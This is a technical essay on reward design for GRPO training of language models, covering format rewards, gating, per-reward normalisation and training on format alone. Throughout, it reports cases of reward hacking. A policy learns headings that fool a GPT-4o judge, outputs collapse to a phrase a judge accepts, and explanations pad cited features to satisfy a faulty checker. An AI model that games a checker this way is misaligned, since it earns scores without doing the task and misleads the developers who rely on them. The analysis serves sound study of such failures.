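Verma prefers this smooth gate to an on-off switch because it still gives a partly right answer some reward for good behaviour. Verma also argues that the gate keeps the reward differentiable, but that is not a good reason, since GRPO never differentiates the reward. The exact curve matters little, because the gate always lies between 0.50 and 0.73 times F1. Multiplying by F1 alone would have much the same effect.

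Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking, but in the book's own ablations, removing it from a later version of the agent made training worse without causing a collapse. That version apparently also used Clip-Cov, a technique for keeping the policy's outputs varied, so the original collapse may have had more than one cause. Verma concludes that gating improves training but is not necessary to prevent collapse. Training on F1 alone did even worse. The agent began to make excessive tool calls, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600, so the behaviour terms were useful even though adding them directly was a mistake.

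The gate also cannot correct faults in F1. In an earlier chapter, Verma says the F1 reward itself stayed at 0.50 while exact answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. If so, part of the gap came from answers that overlapped with the reference without matching it, or from a difference between the training and test questions. A gate based on F1 would not correct either problem.

### When right answers are rare

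A gate that depends on right answers has nothing to work with until the policy produces some. Suppose that, early in training, 10 per cent of outputs are valid and 1 per cent have the right answer, independently of each other. In groups of eight, the share of groups whose rollouts differ in reward, and can therefore teach anything, is:

| Rule | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|
| Added | 60% |
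| Format only if right | 8% |
| Accuracy only if valid | 0.8% |

Even the 8 per cent provide almost no signal about format. Under that rule, a group allows a direct comparison of formats only if it contains one right answer in a valid output and another in an invalid one, which happens in about 1 group in 2,000. With the added reward, the policy can learn the format long before it can do the task.

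These rates are realistic. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem, about 70 per cent of the training steps contained no right answer. A format reward gated on accuracy would have been zero throughout those steps. Verma describes the gate as a fix for reward hacking, not for a cold start, and warns that gating too aggressively on a hard task can recreate the cold start. The search agent avoided this because F1 gives partial credit, so many rollouts could still earn at least some format reward.

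Gating the format penalty on accuracy also means that it doesn't apply to wrong answers. Under Verma's formula, an answer with an F1 of 0 receives no extra penalty, however many malformed calls precede it. If a model answers a third of its questions correctly, two thirds of its rollouts receive no format penalty. The formatting habits it learns on right answers may carry over to wrong ones, since it usually can't predict which answers will be right. But on a type of problem that it always gets wrong, nothing in the reward discourages garbled or badly structured output.

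Verma suggests three ways to prepare a policy for a gated reward: supervised fine-tuning, partial credit, and a curriculum that starts with easier problems. FrameThinker used supervised fine-tuning on 2,392 examples, so the model could already write its commands when reinforcement learning began, and the environment only had to penalize errors in them.

A designer without such examples could add a format reward at first and gate it once most outputs are valid. The choice of problems matters early on. If neither careful work nor guessing ever produces a right answer, the break-even weight is zero, so any format reward favours whichever strategy is more often valid, and the model would be training on format alone. On easier problems, where careful work already earns more accuracy reward than guessing, the same format reward can teach the format with less risk of teaching the model to guess.

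## How comparing answers within a group changes the weights

The break-even weights above come from average rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages. It computes these by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can undo the weight a designer chose.

Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are wrong and four of them are well-formed. With a format weight of 0.1, the well-formed rollouts earn 0.1 and the others earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With a weight of 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. Most implementations add a small constant, ε, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A typical value is 0.000001, so the weight would have to be about that small to change the advantages noticeably.

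The weight does matter in a group with both right and wrong answers. Here one rollout is right and well-formed, three are wrong but well-formed, and four are neither:

| Rollout | Reward, weight 0.1 | Advantage | Reward, weight 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well-formed | 1.1 | 2.62 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Wrong, well-formed | 0.1 | −0.21 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Wrong, malformed | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.90 |

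With the smaller weight, training slightly discourages the well-formed wrong answers. With the larger one, it reinforces them.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same contrast for a bonus too small to ever rank a wrong answer above a right one. The weight of the bonus still cancels when all the answers in a group earn the same main reward, including when they are all right.

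The effect is large in the earlier example of a model that can use a tool or guess. On the harder questions, using the tool earns a higher average reward than guessing when the format weight is below 0.05. But most groups of eight contain no right answer, and in those groups format alone determines the advantages. The table shows how much each part of the reward contributes to the difference between the two strategies' average advantages when the format weight is only 0.001.

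| Questions | Accuracy, in favour of the tool | Format, in favour of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Harder | 0.05 | 0.74 |

On the harder questions, GRPO therefore favours guessing at any practical weight.

### A bonus that caused collapse at every weight

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this cancellation with agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. An agent received a reward of 10 for finishing its task and 0 for failing. It also received a small bonus at each step if its prediction of what it would see next was more accurate than the one before. The success rate collapsed to 1 per cent or less at all three bonus weights tested (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), compared with 49.5 per cent without the bonus. In groups where every attempt failed, the largest advantages were about the same size at a weight of 0.01 as at 0.1.

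The collapsed agents predicted their surroundings perfectly but used all 50 steps without finishing anything. When Wang subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, the success rate reached 51.6 per cent with the bonus and 52.6 per cent without it. The bonus therefore did no harm once GRPO stopped amplifying it, but it did not improve the success rate.

The same experiments suggest that the difference between a prediction bonus and a format reward matters. The agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which is close to a format penalty, and GRPO amplified that too. Yet the runs with only this penalty never collapsed. Wang argues that a small reward is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while the main reward does not, and if the policy can exploit it. A penalty for invalid actions stops varying once the policy has learned to avoid them. A format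 reward probably behaves the same way, unless the better strategy keeps breaking the format, as the tool does.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, normalises the rewards before adding them. It has three steps:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean for that reward and divide by the group's standard deviation for it.
2. Add the results for each rollout, multiplying each by its weight if the rewards differ in importance.
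3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divide by their standard deviation.

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

The main example in the GDPO paper compares two groups, each with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In both groups, the first rollout scores 0 on both rewards. The second rollout scores 1 on only one reward in the first group, and on both rewards in the second group. With the sample standard deviation, GRPO gives advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 in both groups, whereas GDPO gives −1.4142 and 1.4142 in the second group before the batch step. GDPO therefore gives more weight to a rollout that beats the other on both rewards.

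Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO recovers a signal when three rollouts earn equal totals in different ways, scoring 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. That example does not work with equal weights, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and add up to zero for every rollout.

GDPO restores the effect of the format weight if the designer applies the weight after normalising. In the group of eight wrong answers, a weight of 0.1 then gives +0.1 and −0.1 before the batch step, instead of +1 and −1. Multiplying the format reward by 0.1 before normalising has no effect in any group, because normalising divides the factor out. The batch step can also cancel the weight if no group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers.

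### Tool calls and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calls, using 4,000 training examples and four rollouts per prompt. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five runs on a public tool-use benchmark.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | none | 17.88% | 4.74% |
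| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | none | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though by less than a point on format for the larger model.

The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. A length reward resembles a format reward because a policy can earn it without solving the problem. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to decline and its longest responses grew sharply. On the AIME competition problems, GRPO finished at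 23.1 per cent and GDPO at 29.4 per cent. The model had scored 29.8 per cent before this training, so GDPO mostly preserved accuracy while making responses much shorter.

Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. Cancellation may explain part of this for GRPO, but not for GDPO, which applies the weights after normalising. The more likely reason is that a policy learns to meet an easy requirement even when the reward is small.

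They then gave the length reward only to right answers. These are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| for any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| for any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| for short, right responses | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| for short, right responses | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

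The condition removes the length signal from groups with no right answer. With it, both methods became more accurate on AIME but broke the limit more often. On four other mathematics benchmarks, GDPO's accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The condition also made the weight more useful, because lowering it now relaxed the limit steadily.

### Is equal treatment of equal totals a fault?

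In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to image captions, with continuous scores for correctness, coverage and language. They prove that GRPO gives the same advantage to two captions with the same total score, such as an accurate but clumsy one and a fluent but vague one, if the other captions in the group stay the same. This isn't a fault if the designer's real objective is the sum of the scores, because equal totals then deserve equal advantages. GDPO instead uses a sum in which a given difference in one score counts for more when that score varies less within the group.

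Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, use the same separate normalisation without the batch step. They trained a small model to name aircraft, flowers and cars in photographs, with one reward for format and one for the right name. Separate normalisation raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points. They argue that a format reward dominates the total once nearly every output earns it. But if every rollout in a group earns the format reward, each rollout's total and the group mean rise by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it. The gains are also small enough that repeated runs are needed to confirm them, and the experiments used fixed random seeds.

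### When the format is nearly solved

Separate normalisation can create a new problem when faults become rare, because it gives each one a large penalty. If one output in eight is malformed, the mean format score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. After normalisation, the malformed output gets −2.65 for format and the other seven get 0.38 each. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on ε to stabilise a format reward that is nearly constant within a group. That works if all eight outputs are valid, but one malformed output makes the standard deviation far larger than ε, so ε has little effect.

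In this group, four answers are right, and one of those four is malformed:

| Rollout | GRPO, format weight 0.1 | GRPO, format weight 1 | GDPO, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well-formed | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Right, malformed | 0.84 | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| Wrong, well-formed | −1.00 | −0.77 | −0.62 |

GDPO with equal weights discourages the correct but malformed answer more than the wrong ones. That may be acceptable if another program has to read the output, but it is excessive for a missing tag around the reasoning. In this group, GDPO reinforces the malformed answer only if the format weight is below 0.38. Such groups are uncommon once the model almost always follows the format.

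Wang also tried a version of separate normalisation with a capped bonus on the household tasks. It prevented the collapse, but its two runs scored 27.9 and 32.1 per cent in the final test, below comparable runs without the bonus. Wang describes the method as a capped form of the same amplifier.

### Verma's four failed runs

After the gated reward had stabilised the search agent, Verma tried normalising the five parts of the agent's reward separately: F1, grounding, search cost, redundancy and malformed calls. Verma calls this method "Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization" and presents it as separate from the other method abbreviated GDPO.

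None of the four versions beat the agent trained on the single gated reward. The first used only these five parts and failed. The second used rewards for search strategy and became unstable. The third added a gate and ran out of memory around step 213 before learning anything. The fourth capped each reward's contribution and had learned nothing by around step 250.

Verma's main explanation is that the rewards were correlated. An agent that searches well tends to answer and ground its answers better but scores worse on cost, so the separate advantages partly cancel. The problem comes from rewards that conflict, not from correlation in general, since F1 and grounding rise together and would reinforce each other. Suppose a thorough search gets +1 each for F1 and grounding, but −1 each for cost, redundancy and malformed calls. With equal weights, the total is −1, and training discourages the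 thorough search.

This fits Verma's second explanation, that the other rewards diluted the signal from F1. The third explanation is that the gate already made rewards for good behaviour depend on a good answer, which left little for separate normalisation to fix. All three explanations are plausible, but Verma gives no scores for the first two versions, and the run of the third version ended with a memory failure. The runs show that the method can fail with several competing rewards, but they are weak evidence about how it works with only a format reward and an accuracy reward.

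The number of turns the agent took per question was a useful warning sign, rising sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving the model and intervening when the number of turns exceeds about 1.5 times its normal level, though this threshold is based only on these runs.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

The simplest way to stop the weight from cancelling is to subtract the mean and skip the division. In the group of eight wrong answers, a format weight of 0.1 then gives advantages of ±0.05, and a weight of 1 gives ±0.5. A strategy's average advantage also changes in proportion to its average reward, so the break-even weights from the tool example apply again.

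Bay and Yearick compare this method, known as Dr. GRPO, with GRPO and with DAPO, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Discarding groups also prevents a small format reward from dominating, but only if the filter is based on accuracy alone. A filter based on total reward keeps a group of wrong answers whose formats differ. In Wang's experiments, discarding the groups in which every attempt failed prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent when Wang left out the division.

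The division also exaggerates small differences in graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, though the differences in the second group may be only scoring noise. Training without the division improved faster and reached higher rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found that removing the division helped with graded, noisy rewards, but had little effect with sparse, noise-free ones.

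The 0 per cent for format in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment is evidence against this. The reward scales are a likely reason. Correctness had a range of 6 and format a range of 1, and the untrained model produced the right format less than 5 per cent of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation would have strengthened the format signal in groups where correctness varied little. A designer who leaves out the division therefore has to set the reward scales deliberately, because nothing else will balance them.

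### Giving each reward to the tokens it concerns

All these methods give every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if a tool call has the right arguments but lacks a tag, the format penalty also discourages the arguments.

*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes an extreme case from training a model to explain whether a text is AI-generated. The model has to copy the text exactly and insert its comments between tags. At first, any output with a format error earned 0, and training collapsed completely. Many of the errors were as small as a missing comma, but GRPO discouraged every token in those outputs, though most were correct.

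Creo and Ranganath repaired outputs with small errors before training on them and gave each type of token its own advantage. Copied text gets an advantage of zero, because the model should copy the document whether or not its verdict is right. Tags get a small positive advantage, and verdicts, explanations and confidence scores each have their own reward. The final model worked well, but they made several changes at once, so the contribution of the separate advantages is unclear.

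Their method works only if a program can label the parts of the output in advance. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) has a similar requirement. It gives each sentence its own reward for factual support, while tags receive only the rewards for the whole response.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, instead let the model identify the relevant tokens. Their method, MRTPO, starts with GDPO's separately normalised rewards. For each reward, it runs the finished response through the model twice, once with the information used by that reward's checker and once without it. For a format reward, this information is a description of the required format. A token is relevant to the reward if the information changes the probabilities the model assigns at that position. If q is a token's relevance and q̄ is the average over the response, the token's share of the advantage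 is

share = (1 − β) + β × q / q̄

The setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how unevenly the method distributes the advantage across tokens. With β = 0.5, a token with four times the average relevance gets 2.5 times the usual advantage, while an irrelevant token gets half. These multipliers average 1, so the method changes how a reward is divided among tokens but not its total strength.

Zhai and colleagues compared the three methods on database queries, instructions with several constraints, and tool calls. These are average scores for the first two tasks:

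| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3B | 65.37 | 67.32 | 68.60 |
| Database queries, 7B | 70.93 | 71.55 | 73.15 |
| Instructions, Qwen3 4B | 61.12 | 61.37 | 62.54 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | 56.54 | 56.67 | 57.36 |

The gains over GDPO are modest, and on instructions GDPO barely improved on GRPO. The extra passes require more computation but generate no new text.

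This approach could protect the correct but malformed answer that GDPO discouraged, but only if β is high enough. That answer had an advantage of +1 for correctness and −2.65 for format. With β = 0.5, a reasoning token with average relevance to correctness and none to format gets a combined advantage of 1 − 0.5 × 2.65 = −0.32, so training still discourages sound reasoning because of a missing tag. With β = 0.8, the same token gets 1 − 0.2 × 2.65 = +0.47.

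## What happens when format is the only thing checked

The rewards in the last two sections all included accuracy. Some researchers have left it out, either because they had no answer key or to see how much of a model's improvement depends on one. The results range from almost as much improvement as training on correct answers gives to a loss of nearly nine tenths of the model's accuracy.

### Two opposite results

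Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on 17,000 mathematics problems without using the answers. Their format reward was 1 if the output had a box containing a valid mathematical expression, and 0 otherwise. An empty box failed, but a wrong number passed. They added a score for length. If x is the output's length as a fraction of the maximum, then

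length score = 1 − (1 − 2x)² if x is at most 0.5

length score = 1 − 2(2x − 1)² if x is above 0.5

The score rises from 0 for an empty output to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. An output with an invalid format cannot earn a positive reward, whatever its length.

The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, three sets of competition problems. Each row compares four versions of one model.

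| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | On format only | On format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

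The ICLR 2026 version of *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* summarises this as more than 90 per cent of the performance of training on right answers. That figure compares final scores, which include what each model could do before training. Format and length together achieved 78 per cent of the improvement for the largest Qwen model, 85 per cent for Llama and 88 per cent for Mathstral. Format alone achieved 91 per cent of the improvement for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 44 per cent for Mathstral.

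The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher when trained with rewards for format and length than with rewards for correct answers. Its AIME scores were 33.3 per cent and 26.7 per cent respectively, a difference of two problems out of 30. Those two problems account for more than half of the lead in the average score. An earlier version of the paper gave a headline AIME score of 40.0 per cent, from a run on different training problems.

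A small open experiment from 2026 had the opposite result. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a general model with half a billion parameters, and 100 school math problems from GSM8K for training. The prompt asked the model to work step by step and put its final answer between tags. GRPO compared eight rollouts per problem, each of at most 512 tokens. The experimenter trained one version of the model with each of three rewards and tested each version on 50 problems, taking the last number in the output as the answer.

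| Reward | Format before | Format after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 | 1.000 | 0.228 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.335 |
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format | 0.390 | 0.838 | 0.258 | 0.325 |

With the format-only reward, most of the loss in accuracy happened early. After 20 steps, 97 per cent of outputs had the tags and accuracy had already fallen to 0.060. Training on accuracy alone damaged the format almost as badly. The combined reward improved both, and raised accuracy by nearly the same amount as the accuracy reward alone. Each reward had only one training run, so the exact figures could change in a repeat, but the drop in accuracy from 0.228 to 0.025 is too large to be explained by which test questions were used.

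### Why one model improved and the other collapsed

Xin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Before training on format and length, the model got at least one answer right for 94.0 per cent of the problems. Afterwards, the figure was 94.4 per cent. Training therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but enabled it to solve almost no new ones. Xin and colleagues draw the same conclusion and expect little benefit for a model that lacks the ability before training.

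For such a model, preferring well-formed outputs can raise accuracy without any information about the answers. In a separate test with one sampled answer per problem, 87.3 per cent of the untrained model's outputs had a valid format and 61.7 per cent were right. If every right answer had a valid format, discarding the malformed outputs would have raised accuracy to about 71 per cent (61.7/87.3). Training on format alone raised it to 70.1 per cent, and training on right answers raised it to 74.0 per cent.

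The same calculation shows a different effect in the small model. In another run of the open experiment, 41.7 per cent of the untrained model's outputs had tags, and 10.0 per cent of all its outputs had the right number inside them. About 24 per cent of the tagged outputs were therefore right, close to the 26.5 per cent for all outputs. Discarding untagged outputs would have left accuracy almost unchanged, so the format-only reward must have changed how the model reached its answers. The model may have learned to write the tags after little or no working, since a short output is less likely to reach the 512-token limit before the tags appear.

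The two formats also required different amounts of change. The Qwen mathematics model already used a valid box in most of its outputs, while the small model left out the tags more than half the time. Xin and colleagues found that more than 85 per cent of the improvement came in about the first 15 steps. Early outputs often contained one box after another, so the model may have improved mostly by learning to stop after its answer. The length score, unlike the small model's reward, discouraged very short answers. But the Qwen models also improved on format alone, so the length score wasn't needed to prevent a collapse.

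The third difference is that part of Xin and colleagues' gain may come from answers becoming easier to extract. The open experiment's main measure needed no tags, so learning to use them did not raise the small model's score. When the experimenter rewarded only correct numbers inside the tags, the share of outputs that met this condition rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. Accuracy measured by the last number in each output rose only from 0.265 to 0.282, so most of the apparent improvement came from the model using tags more often.

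### The most faithful extractor as a reward

The open experiment also tested whether the best way to measure answers is also the best way to reward them. It compared three extractors on 500 outputs, using the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the answer each output gave. The lenient extractor accepts the right number anywhere in the text, including the working. Another takes the last number, and the third takes the number inside the tags. F1 accounts for both accepting an answer the output did not give and missing one it did.

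| Extractor | F1 | Accuracy after training on it, most probable output | Accuracy after training on it, sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.813 | 0.46 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.938 | 0.32 | 0.325 |
| Number inside the tags | 0.473 | 0.48 | 0.282 |
| No training | – | 0.46 | 0.265 |

Taking the last number as the answer was the most faithful extraction method but the worst reward when the model always chose its most probable next token. The experimenter read the outputs and found mostly small arithmetic errors and no sign of a formatting trick. When the model sampled its outputs, as it does in training, the last number ranked second and the tags ranked last.

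The test had only 50 questions, so scores of 0.32 and 0.46 mean 16 and 23 correct answers, and each extractor had only one training run. This is too little evidence to show that faithful extractors make bad rewards. It does show that the same run can look like a success or a failure depending on how the model generates its test answers.

### Is the effect peculiar to Qwen?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with random rewards, rewards for wrong answers, or rewards for any response containing a non-empty box. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers and 13.8 with rewards for the box, compared with 29.1 with rewards for right answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the first three kinds of reward.

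Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often wrote its reasoning as Python code, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it wrote code and 28.0 per cent when it did not. Training with the uninformative rewards increased the share of outputs with code reasoning from 65 to over 90 per cent. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the increase to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Clipping can strengthen behaviour that is already common even if the reward contains no information.

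Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems before and that training helped it recall them. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that rewarding wrong answers improved the newer Qwen3 8B but not Llama or OLMo. However, it found weaker signs of memorised answers in Qwen3 than in the older Qwen model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions both the memorisation and clipping explanations, noting that the reported contamination concerned test problems and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are.

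Memorisation can't explain all of Xin and colleagues' results. On three sets of problems unlikely to be in Qwen's training data, format-only training raised the average from 5.2 to 14.6 per cent, and training on right answers raised it to 16.3. The model trained on format and length still averaged 55.0 on the original tests with clipping switched off, so clipping was not essential.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains from random rewards in OLMo-2, one of the models that had not benefited before. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of the model from different points in its original training. The versions that responded well came from mid-training, a later stage with more high-quality and task-focused text. In one test, two versions were trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The version from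 before mid-training went from 2.5 per cent to at most 9.5 per cent, while the one from early mid-training went from 13.5 per cent to as much as 80.0 per cent.

Those are the best of 16 runs. The average gains were only 0.6 and 4.5 points, so random rewards are a very unreliable way to train a model. But the comparison suggests that how the starting model was prepared matters more than which model family it belongs to. This may explain why the Llama model in Xin and colleagues' table, which had received extra mathematics training, improved when rewarded for format alone, while Shao and colleagues' Llama models did not.

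Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23 per cent. Apparently, the prompt alone can elicit useful behaviour, which random rewards sometimes strengthen.

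A prompt can also improve accuracy without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method credited with improving reasoning should at least beat the original model when that model is given a good prompt. This test is useful for a format reward because a few worked examples in the right format may produce much of the same gain.

### Fifty unrelated words and a full stop

Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, used a reward that depends only on the surface of the text. An output of n words, of which V are different, scores

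reward = min(n/50, 1) + V/n + 0.3 if it contains a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark − 0.3 if n is below 5

Fifty different unrelated words with a full stop at the end score 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3, the highest possible reward. A sound 100-word explanation scores lower because it repeats words like "the" and "a". If 65 of its words are different, it scores 1 + 0.65 + 0.3 = 1.95.

The researchers may not have run exactly the formula they published. They give its range as roughly 0.01 to 1.3, and their average reward late in training was usually about 0.5. But the formula gives even the answer "Yes." a score of 1.02, so either the code was different or many of the training outputs were empty.

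Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 2,000 medical prompts with PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The trained model did not write lists of unrelated words. On 100 other prompts, its average answer grew from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences. In five examples they read closely, the answers were better organised, with separate points on causes, warning signs and when to seek help.

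Several things probably kept the model from learning to produce the nonsense that would have scored highest. It could already write clear medical answers, training lasted only about 170 steps with a low learning rate, and a strong KL penalty discouraged improbable text. Training can reinforce only what the model sometimes produces, and a model like this rarely produces fifty unrelated words. With a longer run or a weaker penalty, it might have learned to do so. The researchers also did not measure whether the longer answers were medically correct, and the reward did not penalize fluent mistakes.

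### A judge that rewarded headings

A format reward can also enter training by accident, through a judge whose preferences nobody has checked. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case from April 2026, in a project with 16 training runs, one for each combination of four models and four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3 4B answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer. GPT-4o also judged the model on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training.

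For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked around 5 per cent of the SimpleQA answers correct. This rose to around 95 per cent over the next few hundred steps. In a fixed sample of 150 questions that Su examined at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 per cent of the answers correct. Su does not explain why this is so far below the peak. Only 6.7 per cent of all the sampled answers contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0 per cent before training. Of the answers that GPT-4o marked correct, 85 per cent did not contain the reference answer.

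The model had learned a style of longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context:". When Su ran the judge five times on the same answers, the scores barely changed, so the judge's errors were consistent.

Su also asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing the content. This raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent. Su does not report how many of the rewritten answers contained the reference answer, so part of the rise might come from GPT-4o correcting them. But a rewrite by a different model raised the untrained model's score to 20.0 per cent and left the score of the model with the learned style almost unchanged, at 30.0. This would be expected if that model already had most of the benefit of formatting.

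Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same. The problem has not returned in many later runs, but it had affected only one of the first 16, so its absence doesn't prove the new judge is safe.

Other evaluators share GPT-4o's preference for formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. Biased examples making up less than 1 per cent of a reward model's training data were enough to create a strong preference, which training methods can then exploit.

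*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the danger of a checker's mistake depends less on its frequency than on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. In one study it covers, a judge accepted the words "Thought Process:" as a correct answer, and 94 per cent of outputs became those words. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Headings and stock openings are especially easy for a policy to discover because models already use them.

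### Seven faulty checkers and an exact one

This kind of damage is usually hard to measure during training because there is no perfect checker to compare with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that has such a checker. The model sees a request described by ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and whether a program allowed or blocked it. The model must then explain which features caused the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so another program can work out exactly which features matter and score every explanation.

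The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps in separate runs, using either the exact score or one of seven faulty checkers. They scored every rollout in all the runs with the exact checker. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Checker used as the reward | True score after training | Steps with no learning signal |
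|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Uses an old program with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 | 75 |
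| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

The last checker provides the clearest example of reward hacking. It tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, and a list of all ten always is. The number of features the model cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. On new requests, the first run's model scored 0.940 by the faulty checker but only 0.667 by the exact one. The explanations also became shorter, so a length penalty would not have caught the padding.

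The checker that looked only at the stated decision provided no learning signal on most training steps, because nearly every output stated the right decision from the start. A format check also stops providing a signal once every output passes it. The reward then stays perfect even if the content gets worse.

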